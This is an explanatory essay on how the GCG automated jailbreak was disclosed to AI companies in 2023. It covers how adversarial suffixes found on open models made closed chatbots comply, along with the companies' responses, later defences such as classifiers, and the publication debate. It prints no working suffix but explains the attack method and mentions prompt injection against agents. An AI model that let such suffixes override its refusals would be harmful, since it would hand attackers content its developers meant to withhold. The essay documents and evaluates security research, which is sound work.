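# The disclosure of the GCG jailbreak to AI companies before its publication in July 2023

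## What did the researchers find, and how are security flaws normally disclosed?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated method for making AI chatbots answer requests that their developers have trained them to refuse. A group led from Carnegie Mellon University published it in July 2023, a few days after privately warning the companies concerned. The researchers called this warning "responsible disclosure", an older name for what security specialists now mostly call coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker in private and the two agree when to publish. The practice developed for ordinary software flaws, and GCG differed from those in ways that affected how anyone could report it.

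### The attack and its success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. People had mostly written jailbreaks by hand before Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a computer search for them in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran the search on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and study. It produced adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text, often meaningless to people, that make a model comply when a user adds them to a request. Some of these suffixes also transferred to closed models, meaning that they worked on models that outsiders can use only through the developer's service and cannot inspect.

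According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the researchers had broken an open model from Meta and were discussing the result when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. They had not set out to attack commercial products and were surprised that the attack worked.

The researchers then used 388 harmful requests to test whether the suffixes also worked on other models. They counted a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes got the model to make a reasonable attempt at an answer. The results below are for the models available in 2023.

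| Model | Developer | Request alone | Request with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | Google | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The researchers counted successes in a way that favored the attacker. No single short suffix worked on more than 47.4% of the requests to GPT-3.5, and for PaLM-2, whose answers varied from one try to the next, they took eight answers per request and counted a success in any of them. The model labeled "Claude 1" was Claude Instant 1, a lighter model. The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for the two GPT models (87.9% and 53.6%). Zou and colleagues suspected that the rate on GPT-3.5 was so high because they had run their search on Vicuna, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

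So the percentages are a poor way to compare how weak the companies' products were. They do show that strings found on free models could break the products of three large companies, and that requests with these strings succeeded far more often than the same requests without them. Claude 2 was the exception, although in one example the researchers got a harmful answer from it by preparing the conversation by hand before adding a suffix.

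### Why the flaw was hard to report

Three features of GCG matter for disclosure: anyone could make unlimited new suffixes, one attack affected several companies, and nobody knew a general fix.

On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues wrote that automation allowed "a virtually unlimited number of such attacks". Companies could often patch a handwritten jailbreak easily, and writing the next one took real effort. With GCG, a company that blocked every suffix it had received would have blocked only a handful of examples, and the search could still have produced more.

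The flaw affected several companies' chatbots, and OpenAI could change ChatGPT but not Claude or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The closed-model developers also couldn't withdraw the open-weight models on which an attacker would run the search, because people had already downloaded them. Matt Fredrikson, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, said in the university's announcement that even a company with an enormous closed model is exposed to people who learn how to attack smaller, freely available ones.

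Fredrikson said of the jailbreak, "we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this from happening". This pessimism came from work on image recognition. Researchers had known for about ten years that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make an image classifier (a program that labels what a picture contains) give the wrong label. Many had proposed defences. Some built detectors to catch doctored pictures before they reached the classifier, but Zou and colleagues judged that these had "universally failed", because an attacker can learn to fool the detector and the classifier together. The most effective defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the correct responses. Hardly anyone used the best defences in practice, because they needed a great deal of computing power, made the classifier worse at ordinary pictures,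 and usually protected it only against a narrowly defined kind of attack.

Security specialists had drawn similar conclusions about machine learning in general. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, handles reports of software flaws. In one of its vulnerability notes, it described the misclassification problem as a flaw "in the algorithm". On this view, an attacker who can interact with a machine learning system can always fool it, whoever built it.

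The precedent from image models is only an analogy, and language models may not follow it. Zou and colleagues noted that their attack succeeded less often on the newer models they tested than on the older ones, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading. They also left open whether adversarial training might work better on text than it had on images. But a company that received the warning in July 2023 had no established remedy, and a decade of experience with images suggested that one would not arrive soon.

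### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a remedy should be available before a flaw is made public because, according to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, knowledge of a flaw helps attackers most when the people who run the software can do nothing about it. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases since 1988, and its description of the process, adapted from an international standard on handling vulnerabilities, is a fair guide to ordinary practice.

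Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the product. If the finder cannot reach the vendor, or if many vendors share the flaw, the report may go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is compared with other waiting reports. Next it develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch, which removes the flaw itself instead of only blocking one known example of it. Under CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the person who reported the flaw confirms that the fix works. The parties publish the flaw and its remedy only after this, and the people who run the affected software install the patch.

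The notice period is the time between the private warning and publication. Most of the work of fixing the flaw has to happen in that time, but installing the fix comes after publication and can take years for software that runs on millions of machines. A closed chatbot is easier to update because its developer runs the only copy and can change it for every user at once.

### Where the 90 days came from

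People have long disagreed about how much time a vendor should have to fix a flaw before it is published. Supporters of full disclosure hold that researchers should publish all the details of a flaw whether or not a fix exists. They argue that attackers may already know about it, that users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have never heard of, and that companies are slow to fix flaws the public doesn't know about. Opponents reply that publishing before a fix exists reveals the flaw to every attacker who did not already know about it. Taken strictly, this argument implies that the vendor should always set the publication date.

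Project Zero is a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used products. Its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore abandoned that approach and attached a 90-day deadline to each report. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the vendor releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90, although a vendor can get a 14-day extension if it commits to finishing the fix within that time. The deadline is seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw against real people.

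When Google extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company, it cited similar policies at Yahoo, which allowed 90 days, and at ZDI, a programme that buys reports of flaws from independent researchers, which allowed 120. No rule requires researchers to wait, but most either coordinate publication with the affected company or give it at least 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Project Zero Tests New Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

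Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline seems to have worked as the team intended. By July 2025, the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a patch available to users. One vendor's response time improved by 40%. These are the team's own figures, and they cannot separate the deadline's effect from the general improvement in how companies handle security. Still, the 95.5% of flaws fixed under the deadline suggest that 90 days is usually enough for ordinary software. The team has allowed longer for harder cases. It extended the period to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers.

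Project Zero published 95 flaws while they were still unfixed, but maintains that such publications neither help nor hinder attackers much in the short term. A typical report covers one link in a longer chain of flaws, so an attacker still has a lot of skilled work to do, and a patch usually follows soon after the missed deadline. The argument is persuasive for the flaws the team handles, but it is much weaker if a report is not hard to turn into a working attack or if a patch is not nearly ready.

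Project Zero also publishes the technical details of a flaw when the vendor declines to issue a patch or says it cannot, and marks the report "WontFix". It reasons that a problem the vendor will not treat as a vulnerability no longer needs to be kept secret.

### A recent case: PHP in October 2026

The flaws in PHP that became public in October 2026 show how the disclosure procedure works and where it is weak. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and the two flaws could let an outsider run code on a server. The main source is the maintainers' own account, The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but the security team could not agree on a repair and work stalled for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure". They had no outside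 deadline. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and the repair became the top priority. The team had a fix ready for release on 22 October.

Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reported that the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, without technical details. The maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report, and Calif posted a video of the attack by mistake. Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026), who has organised such disclosures since 2008, observed that every additional party raises the odds of a leak. She also reported Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, as saying that his team used an AI model to find the same flaws on the night a researcher mentioned that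 a PHP bug was coming.

The first attempts to exploit the flaws came even earlier, on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, still judged that the secrecy had largely held and had helped to prevent a wave of mass break-ins, but added that the flaws were difficult to exploit and that luck played a part. The first fix was incomplete. PHP released more patches in November, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Still, website operators had a patch to install on the day they learned of the danger.

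### What the procedure takes for granted

That outcome was possible because one project was responsible for the PHP code, its maintainers could say what the flaw was, and the flaw could be patched. These conditions are so common in software that people rarely mention them.

The first condition can be relaxed. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and many vendors had to prepare patches together. Moussouris, who helped coordinate them, recalls that a security company accidentally published the flaw's details 13 days after the patches shipped. Coordinating several vendors is therefore difficult and prone to leaks, but it has been done before, and the DNS vendors each had a patch to release.

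It is less clear what counts as the flaw in a machine-learning system. Software flaws normally receive a numbered entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to the same problem and check whether a given product has it. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked as a thought experiment what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers too. For GCG, one could number each suffix, but the list would never end. One could instead number each susceptible model, or give a single number to the way developers train all of them, but then no company could close the entry by changing a few lines of code.

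Whether a flaw can be patched matters most for the notice period, because 90 days is an estimate of how long a competent vendor needs to write and test a patch. Zou and colleagues expected the specific examples in their paper to stop working once the companies knew about them, but they did not know how anyone could deal with the underlying weakness, "if at all".

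## Who was told, how long before publication, and what did the companies do?

The researchers warned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and probably Meta at most a few days before publishing the attack on 27 July 2023. That was enough time to block individual suffixes, and at least one company appears to have done so. None of the companies announced a fix for the underlying weakness, and in December Zico Kolter could still jailbreak ChatGPT in front of an audience.

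### The date of the warning

The best evidence for the date comes from Metz (2023), who reported in The New York Times on the day of publication that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". Counting from Monday 24 July, the companies had one to three days' notice. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said only that the team had told the companies "a little bit beforehand".

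Reporters evidently had some advance notice too, since Metz's story already included statements from all three companies. The companies must therefore have been preparing those statements in the same few days they were assessing the flaw.

### The recipients

Accounts differ on whether Meta was warned. Business Insider's *AI researchers say they've found 'virtually unlimited' ways to bypass Bard* (2023) named only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Metz did. Kolter named the same three in an interview with Wired, according to Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*. However, the researchers listed Meta along with the other three in the introduction to their paper. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Zifan Wang worked, also listed all four in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, as did the security trade publication SC Media in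 *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*.

The researchers probably did warn Meta, since they knew whom they had told and had no obvious reason to add a name. The shorter lists may reflect what made the story newsworthy, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran the famous closed chatbots, while Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download. But on the project's website, Zou and colleagues wrote that they had told "the companies hosting the large closed-sourced LLMs", which doesn't describe Meta.

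The suffixes also worked on open-weight models from smaller developers, including Vicuna, Pythia and Falcon. None of these accounts mentions a warning to those developers. If warned, they could have considered the attack when building their next versions.

The current version of the paper lists two Google DeepMind employees, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, as authors, but they joined the list in the revised version of December 2023. In July 2023 Metz, SC Media and Carnegie Mellon University all named only Andy Zou, Wang, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. Carlini and Nasr had studied the same question independently, in an earlier paper they co-wrote in which existing automated attacks had only limited success against chatbots trained to refuse. Their later authorship is not evidence that they, or Google, saw the GCG results before the warning.

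### What the warning contained

It is unclear how much the researchers told the companies. The paper's introduction says they shared "preliminary results", but the ethics section says they disclosed "the results of this study". Metz and Business Insider referred to the researchers' "methods", and SC Media to their "data". These phrases may all describe the same message, since preliminary results could have become final within a few days.

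A company that received only a few suffixes could have blocked little beyond those. With the method, its engineers could have generated new suffixes, measured how often their models failed, and begun training against the attack, though a few days would not have been enough to get far.

No public record contains the text of the warnings or shows who at each company received them, whether the researchers sent their code, whether any company asked for more time, or whether the two sides agreed on a publication date. Kolter and Zou discussed the attack at length in a September 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*, but the episode's published list of topics does not include the disclosure.

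Because the date is missing, it is unclear whether to call the episode coordinated disclosure or advance notice, which is weaker. It was advance notice if the researchers chose 27 July on their own and then told the companies. The short interval makes this more likely, although a company could have accepted the date without objection.

### What the researchers published and what they held back

On 27 July the researchers released the paper, the code for their search, their test set and some of the suffixes. The test set, AdvBench, contains 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings of text that an attacker tries to make a model reproduce word for word. The project's website also showed recorded answers from ChatGPT to several requests, with and without a suffix. The researchers had picked examples they considered too vague or indirect to do much harm.

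The researchers held back other suffixes to prevent widespread misuse, Metz reported. In the paper, they quoted no complete attack prompt and cut detailed dangerous instructions from the models' answers. These precautions had limited effect because the website included complete suffixes, and the press soon copied one. Metz printed a suffix in The New York Times, and a nearly identical string appeared in Fast Company and in Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT*, so readers who had never heard of GCG could try it themselves.

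The researchers withheld the remaining suffixes but said they thought it proper to disclose the research "in full". That seems inconsistent unless "the research" means the method and not every string it had produced. Anyone with suitable hardware and some skill could use the published code to make new suffixes, including ones no company had seen. Withholding suffixes kept ready-made attacks from people who would only have copied and pasted them, but it did not stop anyone willing to run the code. In software security terms, this was close to full disclosure with a short private warning beforehand.

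### The companies' public replies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all commented within days. The table combines what their spokespeople told different outlets.

| Company | Public reply | Outlet or reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company was researching ways to stop such attacks. It was experimenting with stronger guardrails in the model itself and investigating "additional layers of defense". | Metz; Business Insider |
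| OpenAI | The company was grateful for the disclosure and was always working to make its models more robust. It was developing "a general and agile way" to fix weaknesses that new attacks reveal. | Metz; Fast Company |
| Google | The problem affected language models in general. Bard already had important guardrails, and Google would keep improving them. It was still tuning the Bard Safety Classifier, which detects malicious prompts, and had an internal team that attacked Bard to find weaknesses. | Metz; Business Insider; SC Media |

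All of these statements describe work in progress. None mentions a change that the company had made because of the warning, or a date by which users could expect one. Michael Sellitto, then Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, was the most direct, telling Metz, "There is more work to be done". OpenAI did not answer when Fast Company asked whether it had already known about the vulnerability.

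Google gave the most detailed and confident reply. Its spokesperson told SC Media that the company trained Bard to resist malicious prompts and used methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge answers against written principles. The suffixes had still worked on Bard with the guardrails it had at the time. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a researcher at Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" and could force the whole industry to rethink how it built guardrails.

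Meta is missing from the table because none of these outlets printed a reply from it about the attack, though SC Media had asked for one. Metz reported Meta's general argument that releasing its models openly speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. Meta was defending a policy that critics were already attacking, and its argument did not address the suffixes.

### Whether the companies blocked the published suffixes

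The Center for AI Safety gave the most favourable account of what the companies did. It wrote that they had "taken preliminary measures to mitigate the attacks" but did not describe the measures. The center had supplied computing power for the research, so its information may well have come from the researchers rather than the companies.

According to Fast Company's summary of the Wired interview, the warning gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic time to disable the exact attacks in the paper, but not "to block adversarial attacks more generally". Kolter apparently gave Wired new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these."

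It is uncertain whether the companies blocked the published strings. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported on 27 July that he had tried one on ChatGPT and that it "worked exactly as described". TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* said that a string printed in Wired no longer worked on ChatGPT, but did not explain how its writer knew. Popular Science reported the week after publication that many of the examples "have stopped working". It attributed this to the warning and mentioned no test. The researchers had only predicted that the examples would stop working, and the magazine may have reported their prediction as fact.

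Willison's result is the strongest evidence here because he ran the test himself and reported what happened. But he tested only one string, once, on the first day, and his result contradicts TechRadar less directly than it seems to. Wired's string was similar but not identical to his, and a filter that looks for an exact sequence of characters can catch one and miss the other. It may also have mattered that Willison sent the prompt with his own program, probably through OpenAI's interface for software developers, because Zou and colleagues had noted that models could behave slightly differently there than on the ChatGPT web page. OpenAI could have protected the web page first, or added its filter after Willison's test.

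Four months later, Kolter thought the companies had done very little. In the December talk he said he didn't think anyone had stopped anything, except by adding a "regex" for the exact string that had appeared in an article about the work. A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern that a program uses to find particular text. He guessed that the company had added it only because so many people were submitting that string. Kolter did not work for any of these companies and was giving his impression, but his team had kept testing the attack, and he had little reason to understate the effect of his own warning.

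In July 2023, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* that if ChatGPT's developers blocked one string, there were "infinitely more where that came from".

### Later changes to ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's tools

OpenAI seems to have tried a broader defence later. Kolter said in the same talk that the team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT around October 2023. The chatbot would begin to answer a harmful request, then break off and say that it would not answer. This suggested to Kolter that OpenAI had added a second model to check ChatGPT's answers as it wrote them. The defence later disappeared. He thought OpenAI had removed it because it interfered with ordinary use to stop a tiny number of bad requests, but he said he could not confirm this.

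If Kolter was right, OpenAI had a defence that worked against GCG, at least for a while, and decided it cost too much. He called this "a matter of economics" and did not blame the company, because he thought a chatbot's answers to such requests did little harm at the time. But OpenAI might instead have been running a trial, or have withdrawn the check for a technical reason outsiders could not see.

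The attack was working again by 9 December, 135 days after publication. Kolter opened his talk that day by asking ChatGPT for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, adding a different suffix from the one newspapers had printed. He had warned the audience that the attack worked only about half the time, but ChatGPT complied on the first attempt, though it noted that hot-wiring a car was illegal. Kolter had chosen GPT-3.5, the older of the two models then available in ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was harder to break. A single demonstration cannot give a success rate, and nobody checked whether the instructions would have started a car, but it does show that OpenAI had not removed the flaw from a model it still offered to the public.

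Anthropic's models changed in a more lasting way. Claude 2 had resisted nearly all the suffixes in the original tests, and Kolter said in December that Anthropic had since added whatever protected it to Claude 1, which had become "much more robust". His team could still break Claude 1 with a little manual work, so he was not greatly reassured. This is the clearest improvement reported at any of the companies, but it is unclear how much of it was due to the warning. Claude 2 was already protected before the researchers contacted Anthropic. The researchers suspected that part of this protection was a filter that screened users' messages in the chat interface before they reached the model. Anthropic may have extended the protection to Claude 1 in response to GCG, or it may have planned to update the older model anyway.

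Meta's next relevant release was Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe so that other developers can filter them. It came out a few days before Kolter's talk, and his team ran GCG on it the same day. They found a string that made Llama Guard label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe, and the string worked on everything else they added it to. According to Kolter, Meta replied that it had not designed the tool to withstand such attacks. He found this strange because the tool is meant to catch harmful content, and people who submit such content have good reason to disguise it.

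## Was the warning adequate, and was it right to publish the attack?

The warning was too short by the standards of software security, although a longer one would probably not have produced a lasting fix. The case for releasing the code is stronger than the case for the short warning. The researchers defended both decisions together, but they could have waited three months and then published everything, or published immediately and withheld the code.

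### The researchers' case for publishing

Zou and colleagues acknowledged that their work could help people get harmful content out of public chatbots. They published it anyway because the method was easy to implement and resembled published techniques, so any dedicated team intent on misusing language models would eventually have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, and the researchers thought theirs added little harm "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as developers built systems that act on their own, and they wanted people to understand the danger before then.

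Zifan Wang made the same case in the slides for a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*. He wrote that a chatbot that says mean things isn't very harmful, but the same weakness "gets pretty scary" in an agent, a program that reads the web and takes actions on its own. Kolter told an audience in December 2023 that he still used ChatGPT "all the time for everything". He wanted people to know about the weakness when they decided where to use such models, and he thought releasing the code was the right strategy. He and Fredrikson also argued in *Fortune* that open study of such attacks was better than secret exploits.

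### Whether someone else would have found it

GCG was close to earlier work. Kolter called it "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with the information an open-weight model gives an attacker. But other researchers had tried automated attacks on chatbots and mostly failed, and GCG's small changes made a large difference. In one test, which required making Vicuna produce an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and the closest earlier method 25%.

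Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had developed such an attack sooner. They suspected that earlier researchers had focused on fooling simpler programs that sort texts into categories, where a string of gibberish would have proved nothing. Models worth attacking in this way were also new. If that explanation is right, the main obstacle had been a lack of interest, which ended with ChatGPT. Somebody else would probably have found the attack, perhaps within months.

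The likelihood that others would discover the GCG attack doesn't show that the researchers had to publish that week. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes an attack on closed models, contains the same argument with better evidence, because a second group had discovered the same flaw at about the same time. Its publication still waited until the affected companies had protections in place, and other companies that might be affected received advance copies. The likelihood of rediscovery is a good reason to warn companies quickly and not to keep a flaw secret for years, but it is little help in deciding whether to wait three days or three months.

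### How much harm the attack could do

Handwritten jailbreaks were common in July 2023, and some worked better than GCG. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) designed attacks by reasoning about how safety training fails. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried, on models that included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. So anyone who wanted a single harmful answer did not need GCG.

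Zou and colleagues nevertheless presented automation as what made their attack more serious than handwritten ones. The two claims are compatible because an attacker needs only one working jailbreak, while a company has to stop all of them. Automation mostly makes the company's job harder.

Kolter conceded that a chatbot's bad advice did not matter much when people could find far worse on the internet. He was more worried about the larger systems that companies were starting to build with the same models, in which a model reads text from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in such text, a technique called prompt injection, and the model may follow them. Kolter thought this was a problem even with the models of 2023.

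If chatbots could do little damage in the summer of 2023, neither early publication nor a delay would have done much harm. A warning about future agents would have been just as useful in late October.

It is unclear how much the warning about agents achieved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that safeguards stopped 89% of prompt injection attacks in a test of the model operating a computer. Willison called this "still really bad", because he considers even 99% a failing grade in application security. Companies had evidently learned to measure the weakness, but they sold agents without waiting for a solution.

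Jailbreaks have since become a matter of national security. According to an Anthropic statement that Willison quoted, the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but described the jailbreak as narrow. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the government's report, said the model was working as intended when it helped people fix faulty code. Even so, it would be hard to argue today, as the researchers could in 2023, that a new jailbreak adds little harm.

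### Whether to release the code

Published code helps even people without the skill and patience to find the attack themselves, and the claim that "any dedicated team" would have found it does not address them. The researchers posted the code for their search, and Wang's slides also link to a public notebook of code that users can run step by step to attack Llama 2. Nobody can withdraw such code once others have copied it, so the researchers were also making a decision about later models, which they expected to be more dangerous.

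Withholding the code would have had a limited effect, though. The researchers said the technique was straightforward to implement, so a competent programmer could have rebuilt it from the paper. Less skilled people could use handwritten jailbreaks. The code probably most helped people who could run a program but not write one, and in 2023 it gave them access to bad advice from a chatbot.

Publication also helped defenders, because developers of open-weight models, whom the researchers may never have warned, could use the code to test their own products. Schneier worried that people would treat the attack as an argument against open models. He called this "a terrible argument", because what researchers learn from inspecting open systems is essential for protecting closed ones. Zvi Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite lesson in *AI #23*, where he argued that open models might be dangerous because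 attackers could practise on them without limit and then turn to commercial systems. That is a reason to be wary of releasing models, but withholding one team's code would not have addressed it.

The best evidence that the code was useful comes from the AI security researcher Javier Rando, a critic of jailbreak research. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), he complained that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet, the contest in which image-recognition teams competed for slightly higher scores, because many papers showed only that a variation on a known attack worked a few percentage points better. He exempted GCG, which he said had revealed a fundamentally new way to attack models at scale, and noted that researchers still tested defences with the original version rather than its slightly improved successors.

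Rando compared jailbreaks with the buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. After the first famous paper on how to exploit it, the important work was on new kinds of exploitation and new defences rather than hundreds of similar attacks. Rando therefore argued that, by default, researchers should not work on another jailbreak unless it breaks a defence that others believe to be robust or reveals a weakness in a new kind of system. Some of Rando's colleagues replied that even incremental papers train people and build a community. Rando largely agreed, but thought those people could do more good working on other problems.

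On this view, the case for publishing an attack is strongest for the first of its kind and weakens quickly for later ones. GCG was the first of its kind, but a researcher who cited it to justify releasing code for a minor variation would have a much weaker argument.

### Whether a few days' notice was enough

Commentators at the time do not seem to have objected to the notice period. Schneier did not mention it. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test ChatGPT's underlying technology before its release, told Metz that the work showed "the brittleness of the defenses", and did not criticize in those remarks how the team had published it. Mowshowitz, in the same newsletter, relayed criticism of Microsoft for apparently leaving an ordinary security hole open 16 weeks after learning of it, but he didn't ask whether three days had been enough for OpenAI.

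The objection that the warning was too short still follows from the 90-day norm. Three days is barely enough to confirm a flaw, let alone write and test a fix.

More notice could have helped even though nobody knew how to write a patch, because companies can also use the notice period to develop and test partial defences. OpenAI, for example, put a temporary check on ChatGPT's answers. Kolter attributed its removal to interference with normal use, which is the kind of problem that engineers try to find before they release a change. More notice would also have let the researchers contact the smaller developers whose models they had jailbroken.

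### What 90 days might have changed

A standard 90-day notice period starting on 24 July 2023 would have ended on 22 October. Kolter jailbroke GPT-3.5 on stage 48 days later, when OpenAI had known about the attack for about 138 days. This suggests that the standard notice period would not have produced a patch.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because publication changed the companies' incentives. A company with a private deadline can avoid bad press by finishing a fix in time. After 27 July, OpenAI had already had the bad press and had no deadline left to meet. Publicity could also have encouraged a fix, since customers and journalists were now asking about the attack and outside researchers could help look for defences. There is no way to test which effect was larger.

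Kolter's account puts OpenAI's check in early October, within the normal 90-day deadline. If the researchers had waited that long, they might have published when their suffixes failed on ChatGPT. The strings printed in newspapers would then not have worked there, at least until OpenAI withdrew the check. Kolter's date is approximate, and the check protected only one company's chatbot. Still, the most likely benefit of a longer notice period was a few weeks of partial protection when publicity was greatest.

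### How three other disclosures compare

Other researchers who reported language model flaws around this time made different choices. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes how Preamble, an AI company, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI. Wei and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, some of which could be private.

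| Disclosure | Private report | Publication | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 3 May 2022 | 22 September 2022 | 142 days |
| Wei and colleagues | Before publication | July 2023 | Not stated |
| Zou and colleagues | 24 to 26 July 2023 | 27 July 2023 | 1 to 3 days |
| Nasr and colleagues | 30 August 2023 | Late November 2023 | 90 days |

Preamble's case offers the most support for the GCG researchers. OpenAI confirmed receipt of Preamble's report within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. But prompt injection had no quick fix, as Preamble explained in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, and the flaw was still there when other people found it months later. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) reports that Riley Goodside made it public in September 2022. Jon Cefalu, who had discovered the flaw for Preamble, then released the private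 report. In a comment on Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), he said he did so because of the news coverage and because people were already using the attack. More than four months of secrecy had not led to a fix or kept others from finding the flaw. However, Preamble does not appear to have set OpenAI a deadline, so the case can't show what one would have achieved.

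Wei and colleagues published in the same month as the GCG team but gave less detail. To make misuse harder while the companies worked on the problem, they left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks and described in general terms how to construct them. Withholding detail was easier for them than it would have been for Zou and colleagues, whose contribution was the search procedure itself.

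Nasr and colleagues followed the security norm most closely. They found their flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI 50 days later and then waited the standard 90 days before publishing, even though several outsiders had found the underlying trick by accident in early August, without realising that the text it produced came from training data. They also informed the developers of every other model they had studied. The lead authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, both joined the GCG paper in December, so people close to that work clearly thought a normal notice period was feasible for a language model.

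Their flaw was also easier to handle because, as far as they knew, it affected only one company's model, so OpenAI could act alone. Even after OpenAI had dealt with it, a reporter for The Decoder could still trigger the flaw in a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*).

### Whether developers can stop such attacks now

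Developers still can't rule out jailbreaks, but some have made them much harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get the better defended one to comply with certain kinds of harmful request. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That was still true in May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described major gaps in every leading model the institute had examined.

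Companies differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore far better protected than any model on sale in 2023, though an attacker with more money or patience might still get through.

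The protection is also selective. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said companies had invested in blocking a subset of dangerous requests, so a model can be very hard to break on those and easy to break on others. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it described in 2025, are an example. These separate programs check conversations against written rules, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI's short-lived check in October 2023 seems to have worked similarly. In June 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack in the GCG paper, and thought the classifiers were relevant to it.

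Filters may have limits. A filter has to be cheaper and faster to run than the model it protects, or companies would not want to use it. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, a December 2025 article in Quanta Magazine, describes a mathematical argument that this difference always leaves a gap, because the model can decode some disguised requests that the filter can't. The argument doesn't show how hard such gaps are to find, and an attack that costs thousands of dollars will deter many people.

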